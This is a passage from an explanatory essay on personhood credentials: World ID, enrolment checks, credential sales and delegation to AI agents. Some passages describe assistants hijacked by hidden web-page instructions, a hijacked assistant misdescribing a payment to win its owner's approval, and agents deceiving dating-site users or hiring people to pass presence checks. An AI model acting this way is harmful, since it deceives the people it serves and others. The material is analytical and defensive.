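This limits the holder to one pseudonym only if the text has just one valid signature. The RSA signatures that *zk-X509* supports meet this condition. It also supports ECDSA signatures, which contain a number that the signer is supposed to calculate by a fixed rule. The ordinary signature check doesn't show whether the signer followed the rule, so unless the proof also enforces it, a dishonest holder could get a new pseudonym each time by choosing a different number.

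A third option is for a server to calculate the pseudonym from something the user already has, such as a Google account. But *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* warns that a single server could try one account after another until it found the owner of a pseudonym. The proposal therefore splits the calculation between several servers.

### The key is also a secret

Since *k* is just a number, it has the same weakness as the key in the family's authenticator app. An agent that has *k* can produce the same proofs as Anna's phone, and the forum can't tell the difference.

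However, copying *k* doesn't allow more than one account per service. A thousand agents with Anna's key would all have the pseudonym 7f3a at the forum and would have to share one account. The damage is greater at services she hasn't joined, because an agent could claim her one account there before she signed up.

Hardware binding makes the key harder to copy. As with a passkey, the key stays in a protected chip, and every proof has to include the chip's response to the forum's challenge. Malware can't send the key to a scammer, and Anna can't sell copies, though she can still unlock the phone for an agent.

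Hardware binding also makes it harder to replace a lost phone. If the only copy of *k* was in the chip, Anna has to enrol again with a new key, and the forum will treat her as a new person. She loses access to her old account, or gains a second one if she is still logged in somewhere. If the forum had banned her, she can now return. A backup of *k* would avoid this, but she could leak or sell it.

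The issuer can cancel Anna's old credential only if it knows which one was hers. Adler and colleagues discuss this conflict between privacy and recovery, and suggest that an issuer could instead store nothing and let credentials expire quickly. A replacement credential would still need to keep the old pseudonyms. Otherwise, everyone would get another forum account each time they renewed.

### Making sure that nobody enrols twice

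The cryptography only guarantees one pseudonym per credential. Enrolment determines whether that also means one pseudonym per person, and issuers can check for duplicates in several ways.

Government documents are the simplest basis for a credential, because the state has already checked people's identities. Many passports carry signed data on a chip, which makes them difficult to forge. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025), a design for electronic voting, uses the EU's digital identity. Before giving a voter a credential, the system looks up the voter's national identifier in a private list, so each citizen gets only one credential per election.

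But one person can have several document numbers. Someone with two nationalities can have two passports, and a renewed passport may have a new number. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry to detect repeated enrolments, but the registry can guarantee uniqueness only if each person has just one of the identifiers it relies on.

The EU wallets, due by December 2026, have a different gap. Each member state must give its residents identification data that are unique within that state, but Porcelli points out that a user can delete the pseudonym the wallet shows to an issuer and create another. An issuer that counts people by pseudonym could therefore serve the same person several times. If it counted by identification data instead, it could recognise the person at each visit.

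Biometric systems compare a newcomer's face, fingerprints or irises with those of everyone already enrolled. They don't require documents, and nearly everyone has a body part that a scanner can measure. But the comparison makes mistakes. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested a system on a database of faces and found that people who deliberately changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. At that rate, someone who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one extra credential, so issuers have to limit attempts.

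As a system enrolls more people, it becomes more likely to reject an honest newcomer as a duplicate. If a scanner wrongly matched two different people once in 100 million comparisons (an invented figure), a system with 18 million people enrolled would reject about 16% of honest newcomers. A large system therefore needs a much lower error rate.

Even perfect matching may not stop one person from getting two credentials. Wang and colleagues describe how someone could start two enrolments at the same time. Each search correctly finds no earlier record because neither enrolment has finished, so both are approved. Their solution is to reject an enrolment if the database has changed since its search.

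Another approach is vouching, in which existing members confirm that a newcomer is real. It requires neither a document nor a scan, and Adler and colleagues consider it a strong way to show that a person exists. It is much weaker at showing that a person has only one credential, because someone could get one through coworkers and another through a choir. A dishonest member can also vouch for fake people, whose accounts can then be used to vouch for more.

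*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which trusted issuers certify uniqueness and people give each other credentials that record relationships and reputation.

Simultaneous gatherings, or "pseudonym parties", work because nobody can be in two places at once. Everyone meets at the same time, in one hall or in many, and each person gets one credential on the way out. This satisfies Douceur's condition that a verifier has to test all participants at the same time, and the organisers don't need to know anyone's name. But people who are ill or at work don't get a credential, and a dishonest organiser can report more people than attended. Gatherings also have to take place regularly so that new members can join.

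Idena, a blockchain project that launched in August 2019, moved the gathering online. Participants made puzzles for one another, in which the solver had to choose the order in which four images told a sensible story. Everyone solved their puzzles during the same short session, so one person had little time to solve them for several accounts.

According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), Idena's tests did verify humans, but hidden groups of accounts soon formed, most of them controlled by "puppeteers". At best, these puppeteers paid people to take the test regularly and hand over their secret keys. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, according to figures Porcelli cites from the same research. Counting people fairly well gave Idena little protection once those people no longer controlled their keys.

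Puzzles of this kind also share a weakness with CAPTCHAs, because a model that can follow a story in pictures can take the test without a human. In *How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works* (Thiolliere, 2026), a Polkadot developer describes a similar system, still in testing, that combines a recurring recognition game with private proofs.

### How many people 10,000 accounts require

Suppose that an operator wants 10,000 accounts on the forum, which allows one account per credential. If the forum accepts only one issuer, the operator needs the credentials of 10,000 enrolled people. If it accepts five issuers that don't compare their lists, each person can enrol with all five, and the operator needs only 2,000 people. In general:

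people needed = accounts wanted / (issuers × accounts per credential × number of periods)

| Issuers | Accounts per credential | Pseudonyms change | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Never | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 | Never | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3 | Never | 667 |
| 5 | 1 | Monthly, over a year | 167 |

Recruiting even 2,000 people is much harder than buying 10,000 solved CAPTCHAs for $30, as the spammer did. If each recruit wanted $20 (an invented price), the same number of accounts would cost $40,000. But the last row shows how much of this protection a forum could lose by choosing the wrong period.

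Porcelli derives a similar limit for a system in which issuers hand out single-use tokens. One person can pose as no more visitors on a site than the sum of the limits of the issuers it accepts. This holds only if every issuer is honest and counts each person once. A corrupt issuer could supply all 10,000 credentials without enrolling anyone, so the more issuers a forum accepts, the more it has to watch.

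Adler and colleagues advise against having a single issuer, even though the point above seems to favour one. People who object to that issuer's methods would have to accept them or stay out, and someone who lost a credential could not turn to another issuer. A single issuer would also have a great deal of power. But if people could get unlimited credentials, the forum could no longer limit anyone to one account. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend several issuers, each with its own limit on credentials. The limits also keep credentials scarce, which gives people more reason not to sell one.

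The number of issuers that will accept the same person matters most. If the forum accepts five national issuers and each enrols only its own residents, most people can get just one credential, and the operator again needs nearly 10,000 people. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether a person has already used it with another issuer. The forum can then offer its members some choice of issuer without allowing each of them five accounts.

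### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs one of the best-known systems of this kind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it. To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, a scanner about the size of a football that photographs their irises. Annett, Keagle and Giordano report in *The Orb's Eye* that the scan produces a 12,800-digit "iris code" and that the person receives some of World's cryptocurrency as a reward.

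World then compares the new code with all the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues explain that World splits each code into fragments and divides them among several parties, which do the comparison together without any of them seeing a whole code. The published protocol assumes that most of these parties are honest and that all of them follow its steps.

World says it has verified about 18 million people, according to Porcelli. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. It also describes three levels of World ID, based on a selfie, a government document or the Orb, and each company chooses which to require. A World ID based on a selfie is much weaker evidence of uniqueness than one based on the Orb's iris scan.

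The pseudonyms work much like those in the formula above. Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals* describes a version that hashes a secret value with a public one that depends on the app and the action. According to World ID's code documentation, a nullifier is derived from the user, the service and the action, so the service can detect repeated actions without learning who the user is. A forum could define "sign up" and "vote in the election" as separate actions and let each person do each one once. The documentation also describes session nullifiers, which do not guarantee uniqueness, so a forum that used them by mistake would not catch a second account.

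### Matching a live face on a video call

In October 2026 World announced a package for banks and other financial firms that combines the World ID app, World ID for Zoom and AgentKit, a product for AI agents (FinWave Japan, *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表*, 2026). World also made World ID for Zoom generally available. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are among those adopting World's technology, and that financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees.

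A bank usually knows its customers' names already. Unlike the forum, it needs to know whether the person on the screen is real and is the one who enrolled. A proof based only on *k* can't show this, because anyone using the phone could produce it. World ID for Zoom therefore adds a face check when the credential is used.

Zoom explains that the check compares three images: one the Orb took at enrolment, a selfie taken on the participant's phone and a frame from the live video. The Next Web (2026) reports that all three must match and that the comparison runs on the participant's own device. If they match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on the participant's video. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* reports that a host can require the check before anyone enters the meeting, and participants can ask one another to repeat it during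 the call.

Each comparison blocks a different attack. Someone who has borrowed or stolen an enrolled person's phone should fail because their selfie doesn't match the Orb image. A scammer who enrols honestly and then puts on a deepfake of the finance chief's face should fail because the video doesn't match the selfie. The check could have stopped the fraud at Arup if the company had required it of everyone on the call. To get past it, an attacker would need access to the finance chief's World ID and would have to fool the phone's camera as well as the video call.

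Nusca's newsletter says the badge signals that participants are human and are who they claim to be. Zoom's description doesn't support the second claim, because the check matches a face to a World ID, not to a name. A scammer could enrol, join the call with his own face and type the finance chief's name under it. Colleagues who know the finance chief would notice, but a new employee might not.

The job candidate with an earpiece would also get the badge, even if an agent supplied every word of the interview. All three pictures would show the same living person, who enrolled properly and is really on the call.

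## When a credential holder lets an agent act

The job candidate with the earpiece has to sit through the interview, but someone who joins the forum with a personhood credential doesn't have to be present. Anna can give her AI assistant access to her unlocked phone and tell it to open an account for her. The forum accepts the phone's proof and the assistant gets an account, even if Anna is asleep by then.

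The objection to codewords therefore applies to credentials too:

1. A valid proof shows that an issuer enrolled some person and that the claimant can use that person's key.
2. Software on the person's device can use the key.
3. A valid proof therefore does not show that a human is typing.

Adler and colleagues accept this. They point out that someone could hand a verified dating account to an AI agent and have it deceive other users. They add that a site that bans agents would struggle to notice if the handover came after sign-up. One sign they mention is activity at all hours, but an operator can prevent that by telling the agent to stop at eleven every night and start again at seven.

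### What the limit on credentials still does

Any number of agents can use a leaked codeword, but agents that share Anna's credential must also share her one forum account. As long as the issuer gives each real person only one credential and the forum allows one permanent account per credential, an operator's agents can pose as at most one person for each credential the operator controls.

This limit doesn't depend on who or what is typing, so better AI doesn't weaken it. It helps most against abuse that requires many accounts. Adler and colleagues note that a misleading post is less likely to spread if its author has no other accounts to amplify it.

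The limit doesn't restrict how much each account posts. Anna might write 20 posts a day, while her assistant could write 2,000. To limit volume, a forum also needs a cap on posts per credential.

### Four ways an agent gets a credential

| How the agent gets it | Does Anna agree? | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation to her own agent | Yes | She has one account per service, and a ban would cost her that account |
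| Lending or sale | Yes | The operator has to find and pay each holder |
| Theft of her phone or key | No | The phone's lock, and how soon she notices |
| Takeover of her agent | No | What she has allowed the agent to do, and how soon she notices |

Anna has a reason to supervise her assistant, because she wants to keep her account. Someone who sells a credential and never meant to join the forum loses nothing if the forum bans that credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if services let people use a credential without limits. People would verify one account after another and hand each one to an AI agent, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for bots.

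Stealing credentials or taking over people's assistants could be cheaper than buying credentials, because it doesn't require getting the holders' agreement or paying them. One piece of malware might reach thousands of phones, and one web page with hidden instructions might take over many of the assistants that read it. An operator who got 10,000 credentials this way could pose as 10,000 people.

### The trade in World ID accounts

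People were buying World's credentials before the project launched its cryptocurrency. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) describes a Chinese news site's report that people in China, who could not yet sign up, were paying as little as $30 for iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa. World acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which someone paid a person to enrol and that person's World ID went to a third party's app.

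On six days in May and June 2024, a reporter visited a shopping centre in Singapore that had an Orb. According to The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*, most of the people queueing were migrant workers following a human agent's instructions. One worker said each got about S$45 (roughly US$33) for handing over the new account. The Singapore Police Force announced five arrests that August and the seizure of more than 200 mobile phones (*Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement*, 2024).

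The suspected offence was running a payment service without a licence. Wong (2024), in *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts*, quotes a minister who said that trading Worldcoin accounts and tokens as a business may count as such a service. The Singapore Police Force also warned that people who let others use their accounts would be liable for any misuse.

Similar schemes appeared elsewhere in 2025. DL News reports that World paused its scanning in Germany in July after organised groups paid refugees and homeless people in Berlin to have their eyes scanned. Morse writes in *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* that the groups reportedly obtained almost $700,000 in cryptocurrency. In Thailand, an official quoted by Biometric Update described a scheme that hired people to scan their irises in exchange for coins that others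 would use.

The lowest price, $0.50 for a verified account, comes from weaker evidence. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports that ZachXBT, a cryptocurrency investigator, shared a screenshot of accounts on sale at that price. The screenshot doesn't show that buyers received working accounts. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) dates the allegation of a black market to late April 2026.

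These prices are also a poor guide to what a credential is worth to someone who wants to run fake people. The groups in Berlin, for instance, wanted the cryptocurrency that people get for enrolling. But the cases show that some people will give a stranger control of their credential for a small sum.

At $30 each, the 10,000 credentials needed for 10,000 forum accounts would cost $300,000. At $0.50 each, they would cost $5,000, still far more than the $30 the spammer paid for 10,000 solved CAPTCHAs. But a credential can open an account at every service that accepts it. A buyer who used each $0.50 credential on 20 sites would pay 2.5 cents per account, only about eight times the price of a solved CAPTCHA.

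### What each remedy leaves open

The main remedies for issuers and services are to bind the key to a device, repeat the biometric check at each use, make credentials expire, or revoke them.

| Remedy | Delegation | Sale | Theft | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware binding | Still works | Works if the buyer controls the phone | Key is hard to copy, but a thief can use an unlocked phone | Still works |
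| Biometric check at each use | Works after Anna passes | Seller has to return for each check | Mostly fails | Works after Anna passes |
| Expiry | Works if Anna renews | Buyer has to pay again | Ends at expiry | Works if Anna renews |
| Revocation | Works unless Anna objects | Seller can take the credential back | Ends once Anna reports it | Ends once Anna reports it |

Binding the key to a phone's hardware would not have prevented the sales that World acknowledged in 2023, because the World ID went straight to the buyer's app and the key would have been bound to the buyer's phone from the start. World responded by revising its in-person sign-up process and replacing fixed QR codes with ones that change, presumably so that a seller couldn't bring a picture of the buyer's code.

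A biometric check at each use is much more effective against theft, because the thief doesn't have Anna's face or fingerprint. Companies are starting to apply such checks to agents. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for them. A fingerprint shows that Anna touched the sensor, but she may not have understood what she was approving. If an attacker has taken over her assistant, it could describe a transfer to the attacker as a phone bill payment, and she might approve it unless a separate trusted screen shows her the real details.

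Frequent checks also make people careless. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) warns of "prompt fatigue", in which users who get too many requests approve them without reading them.

If credentials expire, buyers have to keep paying for them. At $30 for each three-month credential, a buyer would pay $120 a year instead of $30 once. But renewing four times a year would require 72 million checks annually for World's roughly 18 million users. Expiry also wouldn't deter every buyer, since the operators who controlled Idena accounts were willing to pay people repeatedly.

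World's version of revocation lets people reclaim their World ID by having an Orb scan them again. This makes buying an ID riskier, because the seller can take the money and reclaim the ID the next day. But World conceded in 2023 that its precautions "do not entirely safeguard against collusion". If the seller expects more payments, both sides have a reason to keep the deal going.

Revocation can't be too easy either. Adler and colleagues explain that quick recovery makes a credential less worth stealing, but if people can easily cancel one and get another, the issuer may no longer be able to enforce its limit of one per person.

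None of the four remedies stops a holder from choosing to let an agent act for them. Anna is the rightful holder, so she can renew the credential, unlock the phone and pass every biometric check, then let the agent continue.

### Hiring someone to be present

An operator who has no willing friend can hire a stranger. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines listings on RentAHuman, where AI agents hire people. The sample is all 303 listings that were publicly visible and active when downloaded on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the earliest of them appeared. Ninety-nine (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. This doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, because a person can use those channels too.

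Two researchers independently judged which listings were relevant to security. The paper's six categories of abuse add up to 35 listings, or about 12% of the sample, but its test of automatic filters counts 51 abusive listings, or about 17%.

Eight listings asked workers to create accounts. In one group, the poster offered up to 100 workers $12 to $15 for new Gmail and Google Voice accounts. Another listing offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Five more listings, all from the software channels, paid $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency for registering with financial services through referral links and completing their identity checks.

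Four listings were for someone to stand in for another person. The most explicit was for a native English speaker to represent a supplied professional profile in job interviews and daily team meetings, at $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours. This resembles the case of the candidate with the earpiece, except that the employer would meet a hired actor. The listing came through the ordinary website, so a human may well have posted it.

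The study gives better evidence of demand than of completed fraud. It covers the site's first weeks, the number in each category is small, and workers had filled only a small fraction of the advertised places. But one listing for email accounts attracted 87 applications. Applicants had little way of knowing who was hiring, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including everyone who used the software channels.

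Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple filters that checked listings for signs such as requests for new accounts or for contact outside the site. Together, the filters flagged 52 listings, with one false alarm. The researchers expect that more careful posters will avoid such filters by rewording their requests.

An agent's operator can defeat a check for human presence by hiring someone to pass it. Repeating the check makes the operator pay for more of that person's time, but one person can serve many agents. If a forum required a 30-second face scan every hour and accepted any living face, one person could keep 120 accounts open.

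If the forum instead required the face to match the one enrolled with the credential, an operator could keep only one account open there for each helper they hired. The forum still couldn't tell from the match who writes the posts.

### Authorised delegation

If services can't reliably stop people from delegating to agents, they could let people do it openly. South and colleagues propose a way for an agent to show that it is an AI, which person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Their main design extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind logging in to one website with an account from another company, such as Google. If Anna wanted her assistant to book a flight, the process would work roughly like this:

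1. Anna logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed user ID token with information about her.
2. She registers the assistant. An agent ID token identifies it and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens. It sets out what the assistant may do, for example spend up to €500 on flights, and when the permission expires or how to check whether she has cancelled it.
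4. The airline's website checks the signatures and makes sure that the booking is within the limits.

The limits also help if an attacker takes over the assistant. If a malicious web page tricks it into trying to buy a €4,000 ticket, the airline can refuse the purchase. The attacker can still do anything the limits allow, such as buying a €450 ticket to the wrong city. South and colleagues recommend writing such limits as precise rules about which accounts, files or services an agent can use, because a language model may misinterpret an instruction in ordinary language or be tricked. A model can help turn Anna's wishes into rules, but she should review the result.

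Anna could also use a signed grant to let her assistant ring her father with her flight times but not ask him for money. If his phone could check the grant, he would know that the caller was her assistant and that a request for bail money went beyond its permission, neither of which he could learn from a correct codeword. The scheme is designed for online services, so it would need adapting for phone calls, and a thief with Anna's login and signing key could issue a false grant.

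The system can confirm that an agent is authorised, but it can't confirm that a visitor without a grant is human. If Anna gives the assistant her password, it can log in as her and never mention a grant. Adler and colleagues argue that agents with trustworthy owners will have a reason to identify their owners, so people will become suspicious of agents that don't. This works when everyone knows they are dealing with an agent, but it won't expose an agent posing as a person.

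South and colleagues acknowledge that OpenID Connect could also let the identity provider track an agent's activity across services. They discuss reducing this privacy risk with separate pseudonyms for each service and other kinds of digital credential.

### World's proofs for agents

World's AgentKit, launched on 17 March 2026 according to Noda (2026), takes a more anonymous approach. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a verified person can delegate a World ID to an AI agent, which can then prove to a website that a unique person backs it, without revealing who. World calls such an agent a "human-backed agent".

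Websites can recognise when several agents belong to the same person, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. A ticket seller that allows four tickets per person could apply that limit to all ten of Anna's agents together. AgentKit also works with x402, a payment system for agents. A World researcher quoted by MEXC argues that charging for access can slow abuse but doesn't show how many people are responsible for the traffic.

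World later expanded AgentKit to work with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Unchained reports that users connect their proof, generate an API key and link it to the agent. An API key is a string that a program uses to identify itself, so it raises the same concern as a codeword. If someone copied Anna's key and World had no other safeguard, another agent might be able to use her backing. The ticket seller would still count that agent's purchases against her limit.

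An agent is "human-backed" if a person has delegated a credential to it, regardless of how closely that person supervises it. Someone who has bought a World ID could presumably also use it to back an agent.

### Is a human here, or is a person answerable?

Axios reports that companies increasingly want to know whether a human is behind an online interaction. "Behind" could mean that a human is typing or that a person is responsible for what the software does, and a service has to decide which it needs.

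The ticket seller only needs a person to be answerable and nobody to exceed the limit. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know that the account holder authorised it. Requiring a human at the keyboard would add little in either case, and it would shut out a blind customer who relies on an agent. A dating site has a better reason to ask whether a human is present, because its members want to meet the person they are talking to. So does a forum whose members came to talk to people. A credential works well for limiting accounts on such a site, but it is poor evidence that people are writing the messages.

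A person is answerable only if they also face some consequence when their agent does harm. Adler and colleagues suggest that a service could suspend a person's ability to verify agents. Suspension might worry Anna, but someone who bought a credential for $30 would lose only that $30. They also point out that victims can't sue a pseudonym, so legal claims require more than a personhood credential.

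A grant that identifies Anna would help with this, though the law on AI agents is unsettled. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's infrastructure. It is less clear how the law would treat an agent that goes beyond its owner's instructions.

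When a harmful agent carries no credential, investigators may have to trace it afterwards. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard because the victim sees what the agent does but not which account pays for its model. The company that hosts the model can see the account, but it doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere.

The researchers propose that an authorised investigator plant a distinctive marker, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read. The company then searches its logs from a narrow period for the marker to find the account. Because some operators might filter or rewrite incoming text to remove the code, the researchers also use a distinctive combination of details that the agent needs for its task. Removing those details would make the agent less useful.

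In their experiments, simple text markers identified agents almost perfectly when operators didn't try to remove them. The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers, so a scammer with a downloaded model could ring Anna's father without leaving such a record. A match also identifies only an account, which the operator may have paid a stranger to open.

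## What personhood credentials cost in privacy, access and power

An investigator may be able to trace a harmful agent to an account at an AI company, but personhood credentials are meant to prevent anyone from tracing a pseudonym to a person. If a forum member called 7f3a harasses others, the forum can ban 7f3a, but neither the forum nor the credential's issuer can find out that 7f3a is Anna, even if they pool their records. This protects Anna if she criticises her government, but it also protects anyone who has bought her credential.

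### Privacy against enforcement

Adler and colleagues defend anonymity partly because people under oppressive governments need it to speak without fear of retribution. Much of the burden of that anonymity falls on the services. A dating site that spots a sold credential can't warn a forum where it is also used, because the credential has a different pseudonym there. If an operator uses 10,000 bought credentials on each of 20 sites, the sites have to find and ban 200,000 accounts separately. They can't ask the issuer to cancel the credentials either, since they don't know which credentials are behind the banned accounts.

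In return, each ban is harder to escape. If pseudonyms are permanent, a banned member can't come back with a new email address, even if the ban was a mistake. Adler and colleagues point out that strict enforcement also penalizes people who break a rule by accident, so users need to know the rules beforehand. If a forum bans 1,000 members a year and 2% of the bans are mistakes (invented figures), 20 honest people a year can return only by appeal.

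Anna's posts may also identify her, even if the cryptography in her credential does not. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world. ("ZK" stands for zero-knowledge.) Each bit halves the number of candidates, and 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion. If Anna's posting hours fit one person in 16, they reveal four bits, and nine such independent clues would identify her. Buterin has published anonymously by writing in another language and using a language model on his own computer to translate the text into English.

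Refusing a credential has a cost too. Adler and colleagues warn that readers may discount what unverified people write, or even label it disinformation.

### One account per person

Many people keep one account under their own name and another for things they don't want their colleagues to read. Buterin estimates that an average person can reasonably get about five Google accounts. If every service allows only one account per credential, someone has to choose between posting under their own name and writing anonymously about their illness. Zero-knowledge proofs don't remove that limit, and Buterin thinks people could end up with less pseudonymity in practice than they have now.

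Buterin also worries about coercion. Anna's phone calculates all her pseudonyms from the secret number *k*, so a government that forces her to reveal *k* can calculate her pseudonym at each service and search for it. If she had ordinary accounts, she could leave one out when forced to list them. He points to the American government's requirement that visa applicants make their social media accounts public. A separate service could help calculate each pseudonym, so that *k* alone would not reveal it, but someone would have to keep that service running.

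Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each with its own limit, which would let Anna have more than one account. Buterin's argument also applies here, because if everyone knows that people have five identities, an official can demand all five. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should have a right to several verified accounts for some purposes.

In Buterin's theoretical ideal, *N* identities cost *N*<sup>2</sup>. He derives this from voting. Suppose one voter has ten times the resources of another, and resources buy votes. The richer voter has ten times as many votes and also gains ten times as much from each unit of influence, because ten times as much is at stake. The total benefit is therefore 100 times as large, so ten identities should cost 100 times as much as one. The table assumes that the first identity costs $1.

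| Identities | Cost at a flat price | Cost at *N*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $2 | $4 |
| 5 | $5 | $25 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |

Anna could afford a second identity at these prices, but a spammer could not afford 10,000. To charge her $9 for a fifth, however, the system must count the four she already has. It could do this privately by including a counter in the pseudonym formula, as World Chain does, but anyone who obtained *k* could then list all her identities. The price also rises only when one person registers several identities, so an operator who buys them from 10,000 different people pays roughly the same for each.

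Buterin concedes that the ideal is hard to achieve. His practical proposal is "pluralistic identity", in which services accept many kinds of identification and no issuer dominates. Most people can get a few kinds, but each additional one takes more effort, and an official can't be sure how many Anna has. IPTF, part of the Ethereum project, gives the example of Human Passport, which combines many weak signals into one score and helps keep fake participants out of grant rounds. But if a forum accepts any one of many credentials, an attacker will look for the issuer that is easiest to fool.

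### Who can't enrol

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential based on such a document. Some 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity usable for online transactions. Adler and colleagues suggest that a credential that didn't depend on state documents could open services to people who now can't use them.

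Biometric systems don't need documents, but they do need equipment. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Buterin estimated that only 51% to 64% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had smartphones, and World then had just a few hundred Orbs. World has since verified about 18 million people, still only about one in 450 worldwide. Systems based on vouching have reached far fewer. Proof of Humanity, which requires a video and an existing member's support to join, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. Buterin notes that such systems are very hard to join without knowing a member.

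Biometric checks can also fail because people's bodies change. DiResta points out that manual labour can wear away fingerprints and that face recognition may become less reliable as people age. India's Aadhaar identity system uses biometrics for some checks, and failed checks have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations.

An enrolment process can exclude people who have both a body to scan and a valid document. Oommen and Sharma interviewed blind and low-vision Americans about government identity checks, not personhood credentials, but an issuer could easily use the same steps. One interviewee lost access to her benefits account because the site's automated quality check rejected every photograph she took of her ID. The site did not explain the error in a form she could use or offer another way to verify her identity. Another interviewee steadied the camera at elbow height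 to take the picture, then used an AI tool to confirm that it showed the correct side of the card.

The type of biometric mattered less than the guidance the system gave. One participant could use Apple's Face ID alone because it gives sound and vibration cues, but she needed a sighted helper for the face check run by ID.me, an American verification company. Others preferred fingerprints because they could find the sensor by touch. Participants wanted several equivalent ways to verify themselves and help from a trained person. One had successfully shown her documents to a company's employee on a video call, but she said companies almost never offer this.

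Participants also wanted a digital credential they could reuse instead of submitting the same documents repeatedly. A personhood credential could provide this. For a blind forum member, an accessible enrolment followed by years of simple proofs might work far better than a picture puzzle at every login.

Accepting several kinds of credential excludes fewer people, but how many fewer depends on whether the same people lack all of them. Suppose that 10% of people have no document and 5% (an invented figure) can't use a scanner. If these problems are unrelated, only 0.5% of people can use neither. If everyone who can't use a scanner also lacks a document, the figure is 5%. A refugee who has lost her passport may well have no smartphone or local friends to vouch for her either.

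### Refusing, revoking and demanding credentials

If the forum accepts only one issuer, that issuer decides whether Anna can join. It could refuse to enrol her, or cancel her credential later if the design lets it identify which one is hers. A government could keep dissidents from getting credentials, for example by banning the necessary hardware. It could also force people to enrol with a key it controls, as Buterin warned in 2023.

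Large services also have power, because a credential that every major site demands is no longer voluntary. DiResta describes how this happened to the American Social Security number. The government introduced it in 1936 to keep records of payments, and printed on the card that people should not use it for identification. Federal agencies, the tax authority and banks later required it, and private companies adopted it for convenience. DiResta fears a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few issuers control access to work, payments and public life.

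Adler and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- issuers store as little information as possible and let outside auditors check this
- developers publish important parts of the software
- users can have their data removed if they lose trust in an issuer
- democratic institutions oversee issuers and large services
- people can choose among several issuers

The paper suggests a consortium of governments and other organisations could govern the system, much as ICANN coordinates internet domain names. Three of its authors worked at OpenAI, whose head co-founded World, but the paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

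Buterin's 2023 essay gives reasons to doubt that audits and open designs would be enough. World has published most of the Orb's design, but a user can't tell whether a particular Orb follows it or contains a back door. If World let other companies make Orbs, a single dishonest manufacturer could create any number of fake people. Buterin compares the inspections this would require to those for nuclear materials. He suggests making credentials from different manufacturers distinguishable when necessary, so that services can reject a bad batch, although honest people in that batch would lose their credentials too.

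The case for outside audits is still strong. DiResta reports that the founder of Humanity Protocol, another issuer, admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the network had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs". A forum that trusted the larger number would have had little idea how many people it was admitting.

Having several issuers helps only if services accept them. Buterin worries most that one credential will approach a 100% market share, letting services make it the only way to log in. The law can limit this. Adler and colleagues cite a ruling by India's Supreme Court that banks may not require Aadhaar details to open an account. A similar rule could require essential services to accept an alternative to any one issuer's credential.

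### Regulators and World's iris scans

World has faced investigations and suspensions in several countries over how it collects and stores biometric data, according to DiResta. Adler and colleagues report that some governments restricted the collection, saying it broke local laws.

Adler and colleagues noted in August 2024 that governments had already lifted some of the restrictions. DiResta adds that World's early practice of rewarding people with a speculative cryptocurrency, including in poorer countries, raised doubts about whether recipients understood the risks.

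Buterin worried less about the scans themselves. In 2023 he thought that storing a coded form of each iris protected privacy well enough, although someone who secretly scanned Anna's eye could check whether she had enrolled. As an alternative, he suggested splitting the database among several parties, which World now does.

Deletion conflicts with the limit of one credential per person. If World erases every record of Anna's iris, it can't recognise her when she enrols again, so she could return to a forum that had banned her. World could prevent this by keeping a coded record of her iris, but then it would not have deleted all her data.

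### Lost credentials and repeated checks

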